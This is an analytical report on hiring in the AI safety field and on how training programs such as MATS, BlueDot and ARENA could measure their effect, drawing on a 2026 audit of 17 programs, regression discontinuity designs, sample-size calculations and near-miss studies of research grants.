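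Longer-term data on vacancies is limited. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports that the number of AI-related jobs on its board, a popular source of openings in the field, rose through 2023, leveled off in 2024 and reached a record in January 2025. These totals partly depend on which jobs staff choose to list.

Figures on applicants per opening are mostly anecdotal. One AI safety organization received 670 applications for a single special projects role. The ratio at some ordinary employers isn't far from that. Semafor's *Some job seekers have worse odds than Harvard applicants* (2026) reports that the payroll company Deel received 1.3 million applications in a year and hired 2,900 people, or about 450 applications per hire.

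These numbers overstate how many people are competing for each job, because people apply for many jobs. In *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact*, a career changer describes applying for 27 jobs in the first four months of 2025, doing seven work tests, and receiving 50 rejections overall. With four job seekers per opening, if each sent 50 applications, the average opening would attract 200. Generative AI has also made applying much easier. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, based on interviews with staff at AI safety organizations, reports that written applications have become a less reliable way to tell who is interested and who can think clearly.

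### Whether generalists are scarcer than researchers

Kairos and Constellation argue that the field now has a greater shortage of generalists than of researchers. By generalists they mean people who run programs, manage staff and projects, recruit, make grants or lead organizations. They base this claim on two years of running training programs and about 30 conversations with senior leaders. In their experience, a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research vacancy may attract hundreds of applicants but only zero to five who meet the main requirements.

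Kairos and Constellation's explanation is that newcomers can see how to become a researcher but have no similar route into other work, so people who would make good managers train as researchers. They also think that each additional researcher now adds less, especially outside the top 10%, and that AI may automate research before most other work.

The training figures give this some support. There are about 7.5 research fellows for every non-research fellow. Among roughly 3,650 postings on 80,000 Hours' job board, 43% listed research skills and between 15% and 19% listed operations skills, a ratio of less than three to one. The categories don't match exactly, since one job can list both, but training seems more tilted towards research than hiring is.

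Kairos and Constellation made the argument while announcing a residency for 15 to 30 generalists, so they had a program to promote. Other employers describe the applicants differently. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance. A leader at a small research organization, interviewed for *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, said hiring generalists was not one of its main problems, because it had filled its latest operations role through a referral.

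Much of the disagreement is about what makes someone qualified. Kairos and Constellation require general competence, commitment to the mission and a good knowledge of AI safety. Several interviewees thought that an experienced professional could learn enough about the field in weeks, but that the judgment needed for a senior job takes years to acquire. If they are right, employers could ease the shortage by hiring more outsiders and teaching them about AI safety. But a commenter who had run a small AI safety group argued that understanding the field's competing views takes much longer than a few weeks, and that someone without that understanding would be hard to promote into a role that shapes strategy.

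John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025, and many described a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so an organization may be unable to take on another junior even when it has the money. It then hires only people who need little supervision, which keeps out many of the juniors who might have become senior researchers.

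References matter so much because employers with little time to supervise need to avoid bad hires. The evidence they trust most is having worked with the candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague they know. A fellowship gives mentors several months to observe someone, but some employers told Teichman that a three-month project is often too short to tell whether a fellow can work independently or only does well under close supervision.

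Teichman chose the organizations using MATS's knowledge of the field, interviewed fewer people in governance, and reported impressions instead of counts. MATS trains researchers and was seeking donations when it published the results, so it has an interest in showing that the field needs more researchers. But the main finding is partly unwelcome for MATS, because most of its fellows are junior and employers expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years. They expected this because experienced engineers get more out of AI coding tools.

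In BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, more than ten hiring managers said they mainly struggled to find people who cared about AI risk and could lead work without much help, in communications and policy as well as research. BlueDot also recommends its own course as a way for experienced people to learn about the field.

A broader review in spring 2026 drew on about three years of posts and documents about hiring, along with some unpublished interviews. It reached much the same view of technical research, where fellowships produce plenty of young researchers but too few people who can manage them. It also found shortages in several other areas:

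- AI security, which has few training programs despite strong demand
- policy, particularly people who combine technical and political knowledge
- senior operations staff, without whom an organization may be unable to grow
- grantmaking, with only 30 to 60 people working on AI safety worldwide

The reviewer had been in the field for four months and was in a fellowship for people who build AI safety programs and organizations. The review relies heavily on MATS and a few grantmakers, so its agreement with MATS is not independent confirmation. The reviewer found almost no public data on hiring in policy organizations and no solid evidence of a shortage of founders.

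There is stronger evidence that experienced people are scarce than that either researchers or generalists are the scarcer group overall. Junior researchers have faced heavy competition for some time. In *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, someone who had run hiring rounds at Apollo Research described many more good applicants than positions, and said that even very talented people might not find a full-time job right away. Fellowships have grown a great deal since then.

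### People who don't find work

The best evidence on unsuccessful job searches comes from interviews, mostly with experienced professionals rather than recent research fellows. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* draws on seven interviews and one written response from about 20 organizations contacted, as well as informal conversations with more than ten generalists looking for work. Another 25 interviews followed after publication, 18 with professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven with organization leaders and recruiters.

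Seven of the 18 professionals no longer felt it was sustainable to keep trying. Five had started building something of their own, such as a consultancy, and three more were considering it. Three had received a career transition grant or a place in a paid fellowship. These groups may overlap, and the team didn't separate people who had found work from those still looking, so the counts can't be used to calculate a success rate.

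Several interviewees described doing a lot of unpaid work. One had spent nights and weekends building tools for evaluating AI, and most reported spending hundreds of hours on applications, courses and conferences. Another interviewee went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Some had seen others from their transition programs, including people with long careers in technology and finance, conclude that they couldn't get into the field and turn to other work.

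The team found most of the 18 through outreach after the first article, which had described the routes into AI safety as unreliable, so people with frustrating experiences were probably more likely to respond. The interviewers were also trying to move into the field, at their own expense, and acknowledged that this made them more likely to see a problem. Seven out of 18 is therefore not a drop-off rate for career changers, let alone for people who finish a research fellowship.

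Individual accounts show how a long search can push people out of the field. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes six months of treating paid web design as a side project while volunteering for two AI safety organizations. By June, Marais had some promising leads but no confirmed paid work in the field. One commenter wrote that one of their career mentors was leaving AI safety because of family obligations and the need for an income. Another argued that generalists wouldn't have to work unpaid for months to get a job if they were really in such demand, and that the shortage must be of highly skilled ones.

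People who can afford to go without pay can spend longer looking for a job. A program's later placement rate may therefore reflect its alumni's savings and family circumstances as well as their ability.

No program publishes a systematic count of participants who leave the field, return to their former jobs or stop looking. MATS's small follow-up of its 2024 extension comes closest. In *An AI safety career switch postmortem*, a former software developer whose own attempt failed advises readers to base their decisions on a survey with a meaningful sample size rather than on that one account, but no such survey appears to exist.

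## Why no program can yet show its own effect: the 2026 audit of 17 programs

Because there are more newly trained people than openings, a program can place most of its alumni and still add few people to the field. Estimating how many it adds requires comparing participants with similar people who didn't take part. In her 2026 audit of 17 training programs, Laura Thomas-Walters found that none had published such a comparison. The programs that discuss what would have happened without them rely on asking participants.

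### What the audit checked

Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programs. The audit came out soon after Kairos announced its $50 million grant in September 2026. Thomas-Walters used AI to search what each program had published about its results, then checked every figure against the live page.

| What the program had published | Programs out of 17 |
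|---|---|
| Any comparison group, including a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats beside the headline figure | 2 |
| A full cost per outcome, including overheads | 1 |

The audit may slightly undercount published response rates. MATS reported 46%, Arb reported just under 10% for its survey of AI Safety Camp, and ARENA reported that all 29 of its early 2026 participants answered its final survey. ARENA's figure counts only if a survey on the last day is accepted as evidence of outcomes.

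Checking the figures by hand would catch a wrong number, but not a document that the AI search had missed. The 17 entries cover fewer than 17 organizations, because Kairos, SPAR and Pathfinder each have an entry and Kairos runs the other two. The list leaves out ML4Good and four of the nine fellowships in Clay's dataset (GovAI, IAPS, Pivotal and Tarbell).

A few details in the audit were out of date or slightly wrong, though none of them affects the main finding. Thomas-Walters gives the size of a MATS cohort as 60, but the summer 2026 round had 120 places. The audit also says Kairos looked at around 80 people, but 80 is the number Kairos found in jobs.

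Thomas-Walters noticed that the best-funded organizations tended to share the least. BlueDot has raised $35 million and doesn't explain how it arrived at its 25% claim, while AI Safety Camp commissioned an outside assessment on a small budget. Kidd replied that the camp did so because its fundraising was going badly, and that better-funded programs had less reason to. Kidd also pointed out that MATS has the most money of the 17 and publishes a lot of data. Kidd's first point implies that large funders have been paying without asking for public evidence.

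### When a placement adds to the field

Thomas-Walters argues that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have entered it anyway and the employer would not otherwise have hired someone equally good.

Suppose a program has 100 alumni in safety jobs, and 40 of them would never have entered the field without it. If employers would have filled 30 of those 40 jobs with someone just as good, the program has added the work of ten people. Its placement rate counts all 100. Even a perfect comparison with rejected applicants would give 40, because it wouldn't account for the 30 other candidates who would otherwise have been hired.

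The test is a little too strict. Someone who enters the field a year early adds a year of work, even if they would have entered eventually. An employer still gains something by hiring an alumnus who is only slightly better than its second choice. An alumnus who founds an organization creates jobs instead of competing for one.

Whether an employer could have hired someone equally good depends on the job. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the broad spring 2026 review of hiring, found many juniors but few senior mentors. A newly trained junior researcher is therefore more likely to displace another candidate than a newly trained team manager is.

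None of the 17 programs has published anything on what employers would have done without it. The nearest evidence Thomas-Walters found came from 80,000 Hours, which also headhunts for employers. It reported 15 hires in which the employer hadn't otherwise been considering the candidate. Those employers would probably have missed the person they hired, but they may have had another candidate just as good.

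Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, at the time of each hire, who else was a finalist and what they would have done if the person hired hadn't applied. This seems practical, since MATS has already interviewed hiring managers about their needs. The answers would still be guesses, and few managers will want to say that their new colleague was easy to replace. Data on how long vacancies stay open and how often employers readvertise them would be a useful check.

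### Comparing applicants on either side of a cutoff

To find out whether participants would have entered the field anyway, Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design. Researchers use this method when an organization scores its applicants and admits those above a cutoff. A program could do it with past applicants:

1. Decide what counts as success before looking at any outcomes. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time AI safety work 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure.
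2. Take the application scores of people who got in and people who didn't, and subtract the cutoff from each, so that zero marks the line.
3. Find out what each person was doing at 18 months. Whoever classifies the jobs shouldn't know who got in.
4. Plot the share in safety work against the score, and fit one line to the people below the cutoff and another to those above it.
5. Measure the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. This is the estimated effect of admission on borderline applicants.

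Suppose a program admits everyone who scores 70 or more. Among rejected applicants, the share who end up in safety work rises with the score, approaching 35% at the cutoff. Among admitted applicants, the share starts at 50% at the cutoff, so the estimated effect of the program is 15 percentage points. Comparing everyone admitted with everyone rejected might give 60% against 20%, but much of that 40-point gap would exist without the program, because the admitted group was stronger and more motivated to begin with.

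The method works only if nothing else changes at the cutoff. If staff raise a score from 69 to 71 because they already want the person, people just above the cutoff will differ from those just below it. The scores also have to be fairly fine-grained. BlueDot rated its 2024 applicants on a five-step scale, so someone one step below the cutoff may not be a near miss.

Some rejected applicants later get into another fellowship or the same one. A quarter of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied before. The design therefore compares getting in now with whatever rejected applicants do next, which may include very similar training. That is the right comparison for deciding whether to add a place, but it would make fellowships as a whole look less useful than they are.

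Rejection can bias the result in the other direction. In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023), the researcher LawrenceC mentions speaking to a few people who gave up on AI safety after MATS or another program turned them down. If rejection discouraged them, it accounts for part of the gap at the cutoff between people who got in and people who didn't.

For MATS, 18 months after the decision may be slightly too soon. A fellow who starts two months after the decision, spends three months in the main program and stays for a 12-month extension will have finished only one month before that point.

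Most of the data already exists, but applicants supplied it for an admissions decision. Thomas-Walters says a program would need fresh consent or a documented assessment that the research is a legitimate use of the data, and recommends adding a consent checkbox to future application forms. Rejected applicants are also harder to find than fellows, who often have a page on the program's website. One commenter suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to say what they are doing now. For the 63 people on MATS's summer 2026 waitlist, this would cost $3,150, about a sixth of one fellow's stipend.

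### How many people a study would need

The simplest study is a plain comparison of two equal groups, such as the last people admitted and the first people rejected. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares in safety work. To distinguish 50% from 35%:

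n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2275) / 0.15² = 166

A slightly more exact formula gives 170. Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many people.

A regression discontinuity design needs a bigger sample because it estimates the height of each fitted line at the cutoff, where the line has data on only one side. If scores are evenly spread and the lines are straight, the design needs four times as many people, or about 680 on each side.

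LASR Labs and ARENA have such small cohorts that they couldn't run even the plain comparison for years. MATS has a better chance. With its 126 offers and 63 waitlisted applicants in summer 2026, a plain comparison could detect a difference of about 21 percentage points. Three rounds of that size, or one year at its current pace, would lower the detectable difference to about 12 points. SPAR takes over 500 people a round, but probably few of them find full-time safety jobs soon afterward. If the true rates were 8% with the program and 5% without it, SPAR would need about 1,050 people in each group to detect the difference.

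Real admissions also don't follow a clean cutoff. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* divides empirical-track applicants into fifths by the composite score that mostly decided who reached mentors. In the lowest fifth, 16% reached mentors, compared with 31% of the middle fifth, 58% of the next and almost all of the top fifth. Some of the lower scorers may have got through on another track, and MATS let others through on a language model's recommendation.

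Researchers can still use a blurred cutoff through a fuzzy design, which divides the jump in outcomes by the jump in the chance of admission. But here the jump in admission is small, because most people who reach mentors don't get in. Mentors ranked 29% of the top fifth and 8% of the fifth below, and about two-thirds of all ranked applicants received offers, so scoring just above the cutoff raises the chance of an offer by perhaps 14 percentage points. If a place at MATS makes someone 15 points more likely to end up in safety work, the share in safety work would rise by only about two points at the cutoff. Even a simple comparison would need roughly 9,000 people on each side to detect that, but the empirical track had only 1,683 applicants.

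Every stream had a limited number of places, so a researcher could make a better comparison between the last person each stream took and the next person on that mentor's list.

Thomas-Walters's main suggestion is to pool data across programs. If ten programs each contributed 20 people from just above their cutoffs and 20 from just below, the two groups would have 200 people each, enough for the plain comparison. Researchers would compare people within each program and then average the differences, so MATS fellows wouldn't be compared with people ARENA rejected. All the programs would have to use the same definition of safety work. The result would be an average, so it could be positive even if one of the programs had no effect. People also apply to several programs at once, so the analysis would have to account for someone who narrowly missed MATS but became a fellow at LASR Labs.

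A small study is also easy to misread. Suppose 50 fellows do five percentage points better than 50 near misses. The 95% interval would run from about −14 to +24 points, so the program might be useless or very effective. One commenter worried that people would take such a result as proof that a program doesn't work. Publishing the whole interval would make that mistake less likely.

### Whether borderline applicants are really alike

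The plain comparison assumes that people just above and just below the line are about equally promising. Thomas-Walters supports this partly with a set of 60 cases in the appendix to LawrenceC's post. The cases come from an anonymous senior researcher, who listed junior people they had met before 2021, all already motivated by AI safety. The researcher rated how promising each person had seemed at the time and seemed now, often after looking up what they had done since.

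On a ten-point scale, the average change in rating was 0.05, with a standard deviation of 1.37. The first impressions were about right on average but often wrong about individuals. If the changes followed a bell curve, nearly half the people's ratings changed by more than a point, which is a large change given that most ratings fell between 5 and 8. The two people who now seemed most promising had originally seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

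The researcher guessed the original ratings years later, and so didn't take these numbers too seriously. Knowing how someone turned out may have made the remembered impression more like the current one. If so, the real first impressions were less accurate than they look. A single meeting is also a weaker test than the interviews and work trials that many programs use.

Evidence from actual admissions supports the same conclusion. MATS found that application data predicted little of how mentors later rated fellows, and concluded that fine ranking within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". That analysis doesn't cover what mentors learn from interviews and work tests, so their final lists may be more accurate.

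### What near-miss studies of research grants found

Studies of this kind are common in research on science funding. One example, *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018), examines a Dutch award for young scientists. The funder interviews, scores and ranks the candidates, then funds those above a hard threshold. According to Chemistry World's *Award success can mean picking up twice the funding over a decade*, the study compared the six winners just above the threshold with the six applicants just below it, presumably in each round. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners accumulated more than twice as much funding as near misses with almost identical reviews.

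The award seems to have affected careers as well as budgets. In *Inequality in science funding* (2018), Bol says narrow winners from the 2000 to 2008 rounds were 50% more likely than near misses to be professors by the start of 2018. This is a relative difference, so if 20% of near misses had become professors, 30% of narrow winners had.

Another team later looked for the same effect in about 110,000 applications to six funders in Europe and North America and found a much smaller one. Of the people who had won an early-career grant, 26% later won another, compared with 15% of those who hadn't. Among the 1,699 applicants closest to the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the 11-point gap had therefore come from differences between the applicants. AI safety programs risk mistaking such differences for their own effect when they treat placement rates as evidence of impact.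 Even with 1,699 applicants, the two-point gap was uncertain. The team attributed the effect mainly to winners being more likely to apply again, since reviewers didn't score them any higher.

The timing of the follow-up can also change the result. *Early-career setback and future career impact* compared applicants who narrowly missed a grant from the US National Institutes of Health with those who narrowly won one. The near misses received $0.29 million less per person from the agency over the first five years, but there was no clear difference over the next five. They also appeared to produce better work than the winners. The team that studied the six funders suspects a selection effect, because the comparison included only people who applied again, and the weaker near misses may have dropped out. An AI safety study would have the same problem if it followed only the rejected applicants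 who stayed in the field.

The choice of outcome matters too. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a British study from 2026, found that winning an early grant led to more research income later, but to no other difference in academic output across the whole sample. However, women who won gained more citations and influence than women who didn't. A fellowship could likewise help people get jobs without improving their research.

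### Acceleration as a defense

Kidd's main objection is that MATS mainly aims to accelerate junior researchers, so it isn't trying to pass Thomas-Walters's test. Kidd argued in 2024 that without programs like MATS, these researchers would apply for grants, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails. In reply to the audit in 2026, Kidd added that MATS deliberately picks the strongest applicants, and that they would presumably go elsewhere if they had a better option, such as a full-time offer.

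That last point suggests that MATS is better than the other options fellows have at the time, but it doesn't show how long they would have taken to find a job without MATS.

Thomas-Walters replied that acceleration may be easier to study, because the time a person takes to reach a first job is visible from outside. A researcher would check both groups several times instead of once. In this invented example, the fellowship itself doesn't count as a job:

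| Months after the decision | Fellows in safety jobs | Near misses in safety jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| 12 | 50% | 35% | 15 points |
| 18 | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| 24 | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

A single check after two years would find no effect. If each row stands for the six months before it, the average gain is (0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0) × 6 = 2.7 months of safety work per fellow. Counting months worked also includes people who never find a safety job, whom an average time to first job would leave out.

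Whether 2.7 months is worth the cost of a fellowship depends partly on how soon advanced AI arrives. Kidd estimates a few years, which makes each month more valuable. That is a reason to measure how many months a program saves, which nobody has done.

### Mentors, delay and lotteries

A randomized trial would give stronger evidence than comparing people around a cutoff. One commenter with a global health background suggested that, for one round, MATS choose at random among its best applicants and follow everyone for three to five years. The commenter also distrusted studies of past data, because a program could run the analysis privately and publish it only if the result was good. Publicly registering the definitions and analysis plan beforehand would make that harder.

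Kidd gave several reasons against a trial. Mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and they are scarcer than good applicants, so MATS can't risk assigning them people they don't want. If artificial general intelligence is only a few years away, a slightly worse cohort could do lasting damage. The most important results, such as new organizations, also take 6 to 18 months to appear. Kidd thought a trial might help compare the value of fellowships with other ways of spending money, or show MATS staff that they should be doing something else, but didn't expect it to be especially valuable.

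Thomas-Walters's design avoids these objections because it uses decisions that programs have already made. Mentors wouldn't have to take anyone they hadn't chosen, and MATS wouldn't need to wait, because it chose its summer 2025 fellows about 18 months ago.

A more limited trial would also address some of Kidd's concerns. Of the 189 people mentors ranked for summer 2026, MATS could have guaranteed places to the 63 strongest and drawn lots among the other 126 for the remaining 63 places. Three such rounds would produce two groups of 189 people, enough to distinguish 50% from 35%, and every fellow would be someone a mentor had been willing to take. MATS would have to draw lots within each stream, though, and mentors would lose some control over the order.

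Some commenters thought any lottery would be unfair because the best applicant might lose a place by chance, and a program could matter a great deal to someone at a critical point in their career. Another replied that the order among the top candidates is mostly noise, so a lottery is fair if the program announces it in advance. That commenter also proposed a certificate for people who qualified but lost the draw, to reduce the harm to their prospects. Guaranteeing places for the clearest candidates would protect them from losing out by chance, but the study then couldn't measure the program's effect on them.

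One critic rejected the exercise, saying the programs obviously work and the money should go to a talented manager who would use a short-term metric to improve them. But improving the metric would increase a program's effect only if the metric tracked that effect, and no program has shown that it does.

### Exceptional participants and fixed standards

A study that compares the last applicants admitted with the first rejected could miss most of a program's value if that value comes mainly from the strongest participants. Someone who has selected participants for ML4Good wrote that a cohort of 15 exists mainly for its best three, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined. The commenter had never seen anyone admitted from the bottom tenth of the ratings end up in the top tenth.

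Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the program may make the biggest difference for applicants near the cutoff. The result would help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but wouldn't settle whether the program should exist.

Neither side has data on how much the best participants gain. They may need less help, but speeding up an exceptional researcher by six months could be worth more than converting several average ones. The 60 cases also suggest that it's hard to predict who will be exceptional, though those ratings came from single meetings and ML4Good's came from applications. If selectors often misjudge people, some who later prove exceptional will be close to the cutoff, but too few for a study of a few hundred people to reliably measure how much a program helps them. Detailed histories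 of individual alumni, checked with their employers and collaborators, would be more useful for that.

The same commenter questioned Thomas-Walters's description of cutoffs as relatively arbitrary. ML4Good may have room for 25 people but take only 15 because only 15 meet its standard. The design can still work, because it only requires that people just above and below the cutoff be otherwise similar, and the commenter expected the 15th and 16th candidates to be nearly equal. A fixed standard may make the study easier, since staff have less reason to move the cutoff for a particular person.

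### What employers gain from screening

A program can be useful to employers even if it changes nobody's career. It has already chosen a small share of its applicants and watched them work, so employers can save time by using its alumni list. One commenter pointed out that some of what looks like mere selection from the participants' side is a service to employers. Thomas-Walters agreed, and suggested asking hiring managers what it would have cost them to find the same person.

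Employers could save considerable time by recruiting from an AI safety program's alumni. LawrenceC estimates that first-round reviewers for one PhD program spend around ten minutes on an application. At that rate, the 670 applications one safety organization received for a single role would take about 112 hours to read. But if the AI safety program's choices between applicants near the cutoff are mostly guesswork, employers who recruit only from its alumni will overlook people who are just as good.

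### The funder's unpublished evaluations

Coefficient Giving's private investigations of MATS may contain stronger evidence. Kidd expected that the funder had also investigated its other large grantees. He suggested that such evaluations could be better than an independent study, because few outside evaluators have the technical knowledge to judge safety research. Experts disagree, for example, about whether some well-known training methods have made AI safer.

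Others replied that choosing between grants is different from estimating a program's effect. A funder can reasonably back the best available option without knowing how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. Other donors and applicants can't use or check an evaluation they haven't seen. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be preferable, and would fund one if MATS didn't have an obvious conflict of interest.

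*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of Coefficient Giving's staff, describes some of the organization's evidence in general terms. It cites the team's larger surveys and many conversations with people working on AI risk, which suggest that earlier programs had large and predictable effects on them. This is evidence that programs influenced some people now in the field. But a survey of people who stayed would omit those who did the same programs and left, and it would lack a comparison group.

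Coefficient Giving has also said that its grant applicants vary widely in how they track outcomes and that it is considering a project to set clearer standards. If it required grantees to follow up with applicants they narrowly rejected, it could produce the pooled data that no single program has. As of early December 2026, no program appears to have published such a follow-up, though ML4Good hopes to add a comparison group.
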